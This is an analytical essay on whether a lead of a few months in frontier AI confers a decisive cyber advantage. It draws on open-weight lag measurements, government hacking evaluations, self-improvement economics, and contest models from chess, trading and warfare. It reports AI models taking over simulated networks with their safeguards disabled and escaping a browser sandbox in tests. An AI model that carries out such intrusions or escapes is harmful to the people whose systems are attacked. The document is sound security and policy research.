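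Attempts were far more common than successes. An exploit for PHP2Shell has to be adapted to each target, and Wiz said it had not seen a complete attack succeed on the systems it monitors. The confirmed cases are the 24 firewalls, which were in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two of them belonged to an organisation with ties to the US government.

It is much less certain whether AI helped the attackers. The researchers who reported the firewall attacks found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' servers, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the official disclosure, and doesn't know how the attacker learned the details. The details may have come from the leak or from someone who found the flaws independently.

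The other two incidents are weaker evidence about AI because neither required the best model available. One of eMudhra's secret keys was the number 4, and since April 2025 anyone could have worked out all eight from public information. Plex had released its fixes in early August, so users still exposed in October had gone more than two months without updating.

Hacktron tested whether a lead matters for PHP2Shell by giving several models an exploit that worked on one target and asking them to adapt it to another. The leading closed models succeeded within hours, while the open-weight models failed. Hacktron expects the gap to narrow, but the result still differs from the one on Firefox. A published fix helps people with weaker models only if those models can do the remaining work, which was apparently too hard for the open-weight models in the PHP2Shell test.

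October is also some evidence about what happens after a defender's head start ends, because people could download GLM-5.3 by then. Before the disclosures, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by this but is less comfortable with the word "fine". He now expects an expensive period in which the software industry has to change how it works. He also notes that an attacker with the Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit the web page.

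Nobody has publicly identified which models, if any, were used in the October attacks. The attacks are therefore not evidence of whether an attacker several months behind the leaders could do what the Glasswing partners had spent the spring and summer trying to prevent.

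## How long does a lead last, and does it grow?

GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If leads usually last about that long, defenders know roughly how much time they have to repair their software. But a five-month lead can mean a small or large gap in ability, depending on how fast models improve in that time.

### Measuring a lag in months

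To measure how far behind a model is, researchers ask when the best closed models first did equally well. If an open-weight model comes out on date *D* with score *S*, and *T* is the date when a closed model first scored at least *S*, then

lag = D − T

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this formula to the general index from Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag of 3.4 months is the time since a closed model reached GLM-5.2's level, and it leaves out how far the leaders had moved on since.

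In July AISI applied the same idea to hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched Claude Opus 4.5 after five months. The open-weight models AISI tested in 2025 trailed by six to ten months. Lyptus Research estimated that GLM-5, an older model, trailed by 5.7 months.

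The lag was longer on AISI's simulated 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best at hacking even when new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep to a long plan.

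Open-weight models were much cheaper. A full run of the attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs wouldn't help if they all stalled at the same step. On short tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

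A test by the evaluation company Vals in November also found a wider gap on the harder attack. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a report in WIRED, says a restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, achieved about 81% of the objectives on two simulated networks. A DeepSeek model that anyone can download achieved 73%, and sometimes did slightly better than OpenAI's. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's 21. An attempt cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's.

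### Why the estimates differ

The lag is not necessarily growing again, even though Epoch AI estimated six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October and AISI estimated four to seven months in July. The two organisations measured different things. Barry used Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, which mostly tests exploit building, the skill in which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead. AISI's short tasks also cover skills such as cryptography. AISI matched GLM-5.2 to closed models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps those two had made.

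The length of a lead also depends on the date it is counted from. Mantell and Stewart, writing in late October, describe GLM-5.3 as level with the best closed models of six to seven months before. Counting back from late October would give around April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release, roughly seven weeks earlier, would give February or March, before either model was public. A follower falls another month behind for every month in which it releases nothing new.

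Because developers release models at intervals, small differences in ability can change the lag a lot. Opus 4.5 is three months older than Opus 4.6. If an open-weight model falls just short of Opus 4.6, the researchers compare it with Opus 4.5 instead, and its lag grows by three months.

The formula can also make the lag look too short. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 until April, when a new one scores 158. An open-weight model that scores 151 in August lags by only four months, because a closed model first passed 151 in April, but it scores seven points below that April model. This may explain an apparent mismatch in the general index. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026, although eight points is normally about seven months of progress. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a lag of three months and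 about seven points.

Published lags can be too long or too short. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not adjust its setup to get the best out of them, so the lag it measured may be too long. Companies may also be keeping better models private, and Tech Jack Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* reports that Epoch AI thinks the public comparison understates the gap for this reason.

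Any government with enough computers can run GLM-5.3, so it doesn't have to be further behind the leader than the open-weight lag. A government with a better private model is closer, and outsiders may not know how close.

### How often the lead changes hands

In autumn 2026, no developer held sole first place on Epoch AI's general index for long. GPT-6 Astra took first place in September and shared it with Claude Opus 5.5 by late October. Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra soon matched Fable's score. Mantell and Stewart report that in October Google was closer to the top than it had been since February.

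The lead in hacking also passed from Anthropic to OpenAI. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack test. By July, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on it, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

All these developers are American. If the US government can use models from several of them, it doesn't lose its lead over China when one American company overtakes another. Its lead depends on how far the best Chinese model is behind the best American one. The estimates of that gap quoted earlier range from two months to about eight.

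By the time a follower catches up with a given model, the leaders usually have a better one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December test on a better-protected simulated network, where AISI had not planted a route for the attacker to find. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the leader on the older network in July, failed every time.

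A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra turned certain failure into success, while the step to GPT-6.2 Astra only made success faster and cheaper. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections, and nobody was watching for intruders. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

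### The same lag can be a wider gap

Suppose the length of task that models can handle doubles every *T* months. A leader that is *L* months ahead can then handle tasks longer by a factor of

F = 2^(L/T)

| Lag in months | Factor if length doubles every 8 months | Factor if length doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

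The right-hand column is close to the present pace. Epoch AI's index rises by about 14 points a year, and if five points still correspond to a doubling of task length, task length doubles about every four months. At that pace, a follower six months behind faces a 2.8-fold gap in task length. If progress had been half as fast, the gap would have been 1.7-fold. When progress doubles in speed, a follower has to halve its lag in months to keep the gap in task length the same.

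The absolute difference between leader and follower grows even if both improve at the same steady pace. If the length of tasks they can handle doubles every four months, a follower six months behind can handle tasks of about 5.7 hours when the leader can handle tasks of 16 hours. Eight months later, the follower can handle about 23 hours and the leader 64. The ratio is the same, but the difference has grown from 10 hours to 41.

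By this measure, open-weight models were catching up until the middle of 2026. The index has risen fairly steadily since late 2024, so the pace of progress barely affects the comparison. AISI put the lag at six to ten months in 2025, which corresponds to a factor of 2.8 to 5.7, and at four to seven months in 2026, which corresponds to a factor of 2.0 to 3.4. The conversion is rough, because hacking ability may improve at a different rate from general ability.

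The factor compares the length of the tasks that models complete half the time, not the damage they can do. Suppose the leader completes 16-hour tasks half the time and the follower 5.7-hour tasks. If a break-in would take a human ten hours, the leader will succeed more than half the time and the follower less than half. Both will usually succeed at a one-hour break-in and probably fail at a 200-hour one.

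### Kokotajlo's argument

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI progress was gradual and spread among many developers. He thought that during the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all the others could have conquered them. If a similar revolution happened 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it happened 100 times faster, even a slight lead of about four months should be enough.

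Kokotajlo thought leads of this length were fairly common in technology. He expected the leading project to stay ahead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using the ones everyone else published.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he later withdrew that last step because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a leader has made 20 discoveries that its rival lacks, and the rival makes ten a month, the rival is two months behind. If all research becomes ten times faster, the rival needs six days to make the same 20 discoveries, and the leader would have to be 200 discoveries ahead to keep a two-month lead.

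Kokotajlo compares a lead in AI to two cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens with AI projects if each one keeps all its ideas secret and makes progress in proportion to the ideas it has. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, so the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

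Kokotajlo concluded that widely shared progress works strongly against a decisive lead. He still thought one was possible if, for example, a single company did 30% of the strategically important research at the start.

Another objection to the original argument was that a project that refuses to sell its technology earns less, so competitors that do sell can outspend it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a similar case but agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Another reader doubted that a 30-year lead was enough, since the United States had roughly that lead when it invaded Afghanistan and still suffered a political defeat.

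Some replies favoured Kokotajlo's original conclusion. One reader suggested that spying and leaks may not speed up as much as research does, so a leader could build up more secret ideas before any got out. Kokotajlo agreed but was unsure whether this would outweigh the effect of faster progress. Another reader asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo said it might.

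In software security, faster AI progress tends to make a lead more valuable to attackers and less valuable to defenders, unless AI also speeds up the installation of fixes. Attackers benefit from the gap in ability, which can grow even if the lead in months stays the same or shrinks. Defenders need those months to get fixes installed.

### Does a better model build a still better one?

A small lead could grow if AI models did much of the research on their successors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this would make progress accelerate without any more staff or computing power. Better models make research more productive, research produces better algorithms (which need less computing power for the same result), and better algorithms produce better models. Progress accelerates on its own if

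r × e × s > 1

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Growth in the efficiency of algorithms, relative to growth in research effort | About 1, since both have roughly tripled each year |
| *e* | Proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's index | Unknown |
| *s* | Index points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient | About 6.5 |

With these values, *e* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. If a model one point better makes research 15% more productive, the resulting improvement in algorithms adds about one more point, which raises productivity again.

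Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models gained 16 index points between the first version of its coding tool, in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. At that rate, each point gained leads to a little over half of another point, so the process slows down unless the developer adds staff or computing power.

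The estimate is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated their gains, and a METR survey of technical workers found increases of only 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over 16 points works out to just over 4% per point. But these figures are averages over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger and don't rule out it passing the threshold soon.

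Suppose two developers have the same fixed staff and computers and keep their work secret, but one starts six months after the other. The follower reaches each stage six months after the leader, however strong the feedback is. The gap in their abilities widens if the feedback is above the threshold, because progress accelerates, and narrows if it is below, because progress slows.

The companies' own figures from 2026 suggest that AI is doing more of their work. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic as saying that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its researchers' choices with Claude's, Mythos Preview did better in 64% of cases, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

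None of these figures measures how much faster the models are improving. Engineers can merge more code without finding better algorithms, and OpenAI's spending shows only that it expects the coding models to be useful. Fable 5.2's above-trend score could be a sign of stronger feedback, but it is only one score.

Computing power may limit how much AI models can speed up AI research. Researchers have to test new ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of models the other 10%. If better models produce more ideas than a company can test, they help less. Useful ideas may also become harder to find, and developers may run short of good training data.

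This limit partly supports Anthropic's claim that an advantage in computing power grows into an advantage in algorithms. A developer with more chips can test more ideas. It may also gain more from the same idea, since another study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But a lead that grew this way would come mainly from the chips, so a government with the slightly better model and fewer chips could lose its lead.

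Cunningham and colleagues think any acceleration would probably come first in work that a computer can check automatically, such as software development. Much exploit building can be checked this way, because a model can run an exploit to test whether it works. They warn that fairly small differences in skill between developers could then lead to large differences in power. If they are right, a lead in security could grow before leads in most other fields do.

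### What helps followers catch up

A follower doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's research. If most of the leader's computing power goes to experiments, a follower that learns which ones worked can skip the failures. It may learn this from published papers or from staff who move between companies. Stealing a model's parameters would help even more, because the thief would have the leader's model at once without doing any research.

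Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, also saves work, but it may help less with hacking than with other skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American governments, found that this Chinese model was significantly worse at cyber tasks than the newest closed models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not reach the hardest stages of ExploitBench, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. That would make sense if American companies block most requests for exploits, leaving a rival few examples to train on. A distilled model could be close to the leaders on a general index but much further behind at hacking. But the shortfall may not last long, since GLM-5.3 was comparable to Mythos Preview less than two months after Kimi K3 came out.

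Kokotajlo lists several advantages that help a leader stay ahead. The best-known project attracts the best staff and the most investment, and having more users gives it more data to learn from. A large company can also lobby for rules that make it harder for competitors to enter the market.

A leader can also withhold its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Outsiders then can't train on the model's outputs, and the developer can still use it for research. But the developer loses sales revenue that would help fund its next model. Z.ai matched Mythos Preview even though Anthropic withheld it, and nobody knows how much sooner that would have happened if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone in April.

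## Do small gaps in quality decide other contests?

No two governments have yet fought a conflict with AI models a few months apart, but there is plenty of evidence from other contests between closely matched rivals. The slightly better side nearly always wins some kinds of contest, although even a large advantage has little effect on who wins others. The rules often matter as much as the size of the gap.

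### A formula for contests

Economists describe such cases with a contest success function, which turns the strength of each side into a chance of winning. The best-known one comes from Gordon Tullock, who studied how people compete for favours from governments. If one side has strength *x* and the other *y*, the first side wins with probability

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent *m* describes how little luck matters. If *m* is 0, the contest is a coin toss, whatever the two strengths are. As *m* grows, the same advantage gives the stronger side a higher chance of winning.

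| Advantage in strength | Chance of winning if *m* = 1 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.2% | 51% | 55% |
| 10% | 52% | 62% | 87% |
| 100% | 67% | 97% | over 99.9% |

If strength is quality multiplied by effort, a rival can cancel a 10% lead in quality with 10% more effort, whatever the value of *m*. A high *m* therefore makes a small lead in money or computers more valuable, as well as a small lead in quality.

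Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that a classic set of equations for military combat is the extreme case of this formula. In those equations, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised, the stronger force always wins, as if *m* were infinite. Hirshleifer also proposes an alternative in which the difference between the two strengths matters, not their ratio:

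p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − y)))

Here *k* corresponds to *m*. The curve has the same shape as the one used for Epoch AI's index, with a rival's strength in place of a benchmark's difficulty.

The two formulas can give very different answers. With *k* at 0.04, a side with a strength of 110 beats one with 100 about 60% of the time, and a side with 1,100 beats one with 1,000 about 98% of the time. Under Tullock's formula, the chances would be the same in both cases because the advantage is 10% each time.

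Under Tullock's formula, a side that puts in nothing loses everything, while under Hirshleifer's it keeps a small chance of winning or a small share of the prize, about 2% if its opponent has a strength of 100. Hirshleifer thinks his version suits conflicts in which the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. Computer networks seem closer to this description than to an open battlefield, since a government can keep backups offline and an intruder rarely knows the whole network.

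Hirshleifer's model also shows that stakes can matter more than quality. In one example, two sides are equally effective, but the prize is worth 400 to one and 100 to the other. The first side's best choice is to spend about 66 on the contest and the second's is to spend nothing, which gives the first side 93% of the prize. A government with a slightly worse AI model could likewise win by spending more if it cared much more about the outcome.

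### Chess: many games, and many draws

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If a player is rated Δ points above an opponent, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, a player with a 20-point rating advantage has an expected score of 52.9%. Without draws, that player would win about 53% of games, so a single game is weak evidence of which player is better.

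The better player is much more likely to win a long match than a single game. If the games are independent and there are no draws, the better player wins a 101-game match about 72% of the time and a 1,001-game match about 97% of the time. The gap in skill is the same, but good and bad luck mostly cancel out over many games. In Tullock's formula, playing 101 games instead of one raises *m* from 1 to about 8, and playing 1,001 raises it to about 29.

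Strong chess programs draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, so organisers often make them start from openings that favour one side. Each program then plays both sides of the opening.

The effect of draws on a small gap in quality depends on which games they replace. The table shows a 101-game match in which the programs draw 90% of the time (an invented figure).

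| | Better program wins the match | Match tied | Better program loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draws | 72% | – | 28% |
| 90% draws, better program still scores 52.9% | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| 90% draws, better program wins 53% of the other games | 51% | 12% | 37% |

In the middle row, the draws mostly replace games that the better program would have lost. It wins about 8% of all games and loses about 2%, so luck matters little and a long match will almost certainly show which program is better. In the bottom row, the draws replace wins and losses in proportion, so the better program's expected score falls to 50.3% and the rating gap shrinks from 20 points to about two.

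The bottom row is probably the better guide when both programs play almost perfectly. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, the weaker program eventually makes too few mistakes for the stronger one to exploit, and improving the stronger program further wins it hardly any more games. Attacks on very secure software could go the same way. If neither of two attackers can break into a system, it makes no difference which has the better model.

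### Trading: races won by microseconds

High-speed trading is the clearest case of tiny gaps deciding a contest. A future and a fund that both follow the S&P 500, an index of American shares, should move together. When the price of one changes first, a trader can make an almost certain profit by trading the other at its old price. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied how long these opportunities lasted. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, the median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each opportunity stayed about the same. Firms had spent heavily to become faster, and the profit still went to whichever firm was fastest.

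Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured such races directly, using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The messages included orders that arrived too late, which ordinary market data leave out, so the researchers could see the losers as well as the winners.

For a typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, they found a race about once a minute. Most often, the winner beat the next firm by five to ten millionths of a second. Luck had little influence once the orders reached the exchange. In about 4% of races, small random delays in the exchange's computers let the order that arrived second win.

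The top three firms won about 55% of the races, and the top six won 82%. The top six also accounted for 87% of the losses, because they entered so many races and often lost to each other. They had a large advantage over slower firms, but none of them held a lasting monopoly.

The average race was worth only about £2, and roughly 90% were worth less than £7. About a fifth lost money when measured against the price one second later. But the races made up about 22% of all trading in these shares, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake in such races across the world's stock markets.

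A small advantage can be profitable if a firm can use it often enough. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, who used to help run the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying that the firm was right 50.75% of the time. On a single bet, that is hardly better than tossing a coin. After 10,000 independent bets of equal size, a firm with that record would have about a 93% chance of being ahead.

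Speed is decisive on these exchanges because their rules have them handle orders one at a time, so even if several firms react almost simultaneously, one gets the whole trade. Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then holding an auction in which the best price wins. A firm ten microseconds faster than its rival would then get into an earlier auction only about once in 10,000 races, so the gap in speed would almost stop mattering.

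Software makers can make a small lead in speed less useful to attackers by keeping each fix private until release and getting it installed within hours, although nobody can impose an auction on attackers.

### Tanks in the desert: technology and skill together

In the 1991 Gulf War, a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and lost about 240 of its 795,000 troops. That loss rate, fewer than one in 3,000, was less than a tenth of Israel's in its 1967 victory. Biddle (1996) argued in *Victory Misunderstood* that the coalition's advanced weapons had such an extreme effect only because the Iraqis made mistakes, whereas many people had concluded that the weapons had transformed war.

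His main example is a battle at a map line called 73 Easting. American armoured units attacked a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard during a sandstorm and destroyed 113 armoured vehicles, while losing only one of their own to Iraqi fire. The American tanks had thermal sights, which detect heat and let the crews see through the sand.

But the Iraqis had parked their tanks behind heaps of sand instead of digging them into the ground. The heaps were easy to spot from thousands of metres away and did not stop American shells. The Iraqi lookouts also sent no warning. After weeks of air attack, many crews had learned to shelter outside their vehicles, so some tanks were empty when the ground attack began.

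Biddle used computer simulations of this battle to test what would have happened without some of the Iraqi mistakes or American advantages. The table shows how many of their almost 70 vehicles the Americans lost in each simulation.

| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Exposed positions and no warning | 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Exposed positions | about 2 |
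| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Neither | almost 50 |
| Control of the air only | Exposed positions and no warning | 16 |
| Control of the air only | Exposed positions | 39 |
| Neither | Exposed positions and no warning | 40 |

American technology and Iraqi mistakes multiplied each other's effects. With both technological advantages, the Americans lost hardly any vehicles as long as the Iraqis made at least one of the two mistakes. When the Iraqis made neither, the Americans suffered heavy losses despite having the same technology. American skill also mattered. In another simulation, the Americans kept all their technology and the Iraqis made both mistakes, but the American formation was strung out, as a poorly trained unit's might be. American losses rose from two vehicles to more than 25.

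For software, this means that an attacker gains more from a better AI model when the defender leaves serious flaws open or fails to notice intruders. Biddle also found that better technology raises the standard a defender has to meet. Fixing one of the Iraqis' two mistakes hardly helped them against the full American technology, but it more than doubled the attacker's losses when the attacker had no thermal sights.

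The simulated defence without mistakes was better than any Iraqi unit could realistically have managed. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), his reply to four critics, Biddle explains that the simulation gave the Iraqis American-quality skills in everything except the two mistakes. Removing those mistakes therefore left well-trained soldiers with Iraqi equipment.

Biddle describes three rival explanations. Daryl Press argued that superior technology and superior skill were each enough for the coalition to win. Thomas Keaney emphasised air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts emphasised the coalition's better awareness of what was happening on the battlefield.

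Press had two main examples. At Burqan, US Marines with older equipment defeated an Iraqi counterattack without loss, and Press took this to suggest that skill was enough. Biddle replied that the Marines were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi Al Batin, Iraqi tanks fought at close range and still lost badly, and Press took this as a sign that even a skilled defence could not stop the American M1 tank. Biddle answered that the Iraqis there were not skilled. At least 76 of their T-72 tanks scored a combined total of four to 11 hits, though they still destroyed four M1s.

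Biddle and Press disagree partly because they were explaining different things. Biddle wanted to explain why the coalition lost so few soldiers, and he wrote that its victory was no surprise. Press was asking why the war was so one-sided. Both could be right if the coalition had enough advantages to win in any case but needed the combination to lose so few soldiers. The difference matters to a government judging whether a lead is decisive, because an advantage that only reduces the winner's losses does not change who wins. It may, however, make a government more willing to start the war.

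The gap in 1991 was also large. In the sandstorm, thermal sights let American crews see more than 1,600 metres further than their opponents. Biddle's simulations removed whole technologies, so they can't show what a slightly better sight would have done.

### Hacking contests

Capture-the-flag events are the contests closest to real cyber conflict. Teams break into practice systems to retrieve hidden pieces of text called flags. In the attack/defence form, each team also has to protect its own system.

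*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches between teams of AI agents. Each team received an identical vulnerable computer. One agent tried to repair it while another tried to break into the opponent's. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and teams scored points for capturing flags and for keeping their own services running.

Defence looked much easier than attack only when any repair counted as a success. Teams repaired at least one flaw 54.3% of the time and got into the opponent's computer 28.3% of the time, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. But some repairs broke the service the team was supposed to protect. Teams repaired a flaw and kept the service fully available only 23.9% of the time, and they did both while also keeping the attacker out only 15.2% of the time.

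Neither of these lower rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, but the sample is too small to show that attack and defence are equally hard. Under the strictest measure of defence, the data are consistent with anything from an advantage of about four percentage points for defenders to one of 30 points for attackers.

Twelve of the 23 matches ended in a draw, usually because neither team captured a flag or lost any points for its own services. Only three of the 11 wins came from capturing flags. In the other eight, the winner had kept its services running better. People sometimes redirected the agents during the matches, so the results don't reflect only the AI's own ability.

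Every agent in these matches used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the experiment can't show what a better model would have achieved. It does show that results vary even when quality is equal, since nearly half the matches produced a winner. If a slightly better model won 60% of the matches that had a winner, researchers would need about 400 matches, at this rate of draws, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test.

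*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) tested a model called alias1 against GPT-5 and against Claude Sonnet 4 in 20-minute matches on ten computers. Two pairings are too few to show how results change as the gap between models grows.

A much larger contest compared people who had AI agents with people who didn't. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, held NeuroGrid in November 2025, with 36 challenges over 72 hours. Teams had no opponents to defend against. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports results for 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision and 958 human-only teams.

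About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. Across all teams, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human teams' rate. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio fell to 1.69, and SecurityBrief UK gives the solve rates as 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams. The best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team, and there were three challenges that no AI team solved. But the best AI teams were several times faster than the best human teams.

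The AI advantage was largest on challenges of medium difficulty and smaller on the hardest ones. In exploit tests, too, the gap between two models depends on how hard the work is for each of them. But teams chose whether to use AI, so some of the difference may come from differences between the teams themselves. NeuroGrid also compared having agents with having none, which is a much larger difference than a few months of model progress.

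*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), written by the developers of one AI entry, gives a different account. It shares its main title with the study of 23 matches and covers the same software, which it reports won the $50,000 top prize at NeuroGrid with 41 of 45 flags. It concludes that well-built agents have effectively solved contests without opponents, and calls for more attack/defence events. The speed of the best AI teams supports this conclusion better than the overall ranking does, because a human team solved the most challenges.

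When many teams in a hacking contest can solve every challenge, only speed separates them. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that two teams solved every challenge in the 2024 contest, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The challenges and the teams also changed, so these counts don't measure how much anyone improved. But the team that finished first in 2026 may have been hardly more capable than the one that finished fifteenth.

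### Which of these features network conflict has

Repetition helped the better chess player because the prize went to whoever won more games. Attacks on many organisations often work differently because each break-in has its own value. If one attacker has a 53% chance of success against each of 1,000 targets and another has a 47% chance, they will break into about 530 and 470. The better attacker is almost certain to break into more, but the difference in damage is small.

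Repetition could still turn a small gap in quality into a large gap in results if the attacker had to pass a threshold. Suppose a power grid keeps working until attackers disable more than 500 of its 1,000 substations. An attacker with a 53% chance at each substation would bring down the grid about 97% of the time, and one with a 47% chance only about 3% of the time. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If all the substations run the same software, one flaw may let the attacker disable all of them, so the attacker in effect makes one attempt instead of 1,000.

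Luck seems to matter a good deal in network attacks, except when one model can do something that the other can't. Test results give a rough estimate of how much it matters if we treat the length of task a model can handle as its strength in Tullock's formula, and the task's difficulty as its opponent's strength. A model with an eight-point lead on Epoch AI's index can handle tasks about three times as long, but on Anthropic's CyScenarioBench that lead only doubled the odds of success. This gives an *m* of about 0.6, lower than for a single game of chess. In the test on Chrome's V8 engine, Mythos Preview's lead of about four months meant it could handle tasks about twice as long, and it multiplied the odds of escaping the sandbox by about 20, which gives an *m* of about 4. These tests had no human defenders, who could make luck matter more or less.

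Network conflict is winner-takes-all only in some cases. Two attackers can use the same flaw, so an attacker who is slightly slower than another may lose nothing. A race between an attacker and a defender over one computer is closer to the trading case, because a fix makes the exploit useless on that computer but may not remove an intruder who is already inside. But the margins are usually days or months, not microseconds, and an organisation's patching speed affects them more than a slight lead in models does.

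Network conflict can most closely resemble a trading race in leaving the loser no time to copy the winner. A trader who loses a race can't study the winner and try again for the same prize, and a government hit by a surprise attack lasting a few hours can't train a better model or rebuild its networks before the attack ends. Over a longer conflict, the government can repair flaws, copy the attacker's methods and perhaps obtain a comparable model. A slight lead should therefore matter most in a short, well-prepared attack on a defender who has left a vulnerability open, and less the longer the conflict lasts.

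## When would a cyber advantage be decisive?

A cyber advantage is decisive only if it lets a government impose an outcome on its rival, and finding far more security flaws than the rival isn't enough for that. The government needs a way into systems the rival can't do without, and the damage has to last until the rival gives in or soldiers have taken what the government wants. The government also has to be confident enough to strike, and the rival must have no effective way to hit back. A lead that meets only some of these conditions can still be valuable.

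### What happened in Ukraine

Cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although Russia had skilled hackers, Ukraine was digitally advanced, and many experts had expected a sweeping cyber offensive to be decisive. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), attributes this to the work that cyberattacks require. A sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, so it is hard to have one ready when an army needs it.

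Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, instead takes Russia's preference for conventional weapons as some evidence that cyber operations offer attackers less than people had believed. If CNAS is right, AI could remove the main obstacle by doing the work, but faster hacking will change less if missiles are a more reliable way to destroy a power station.

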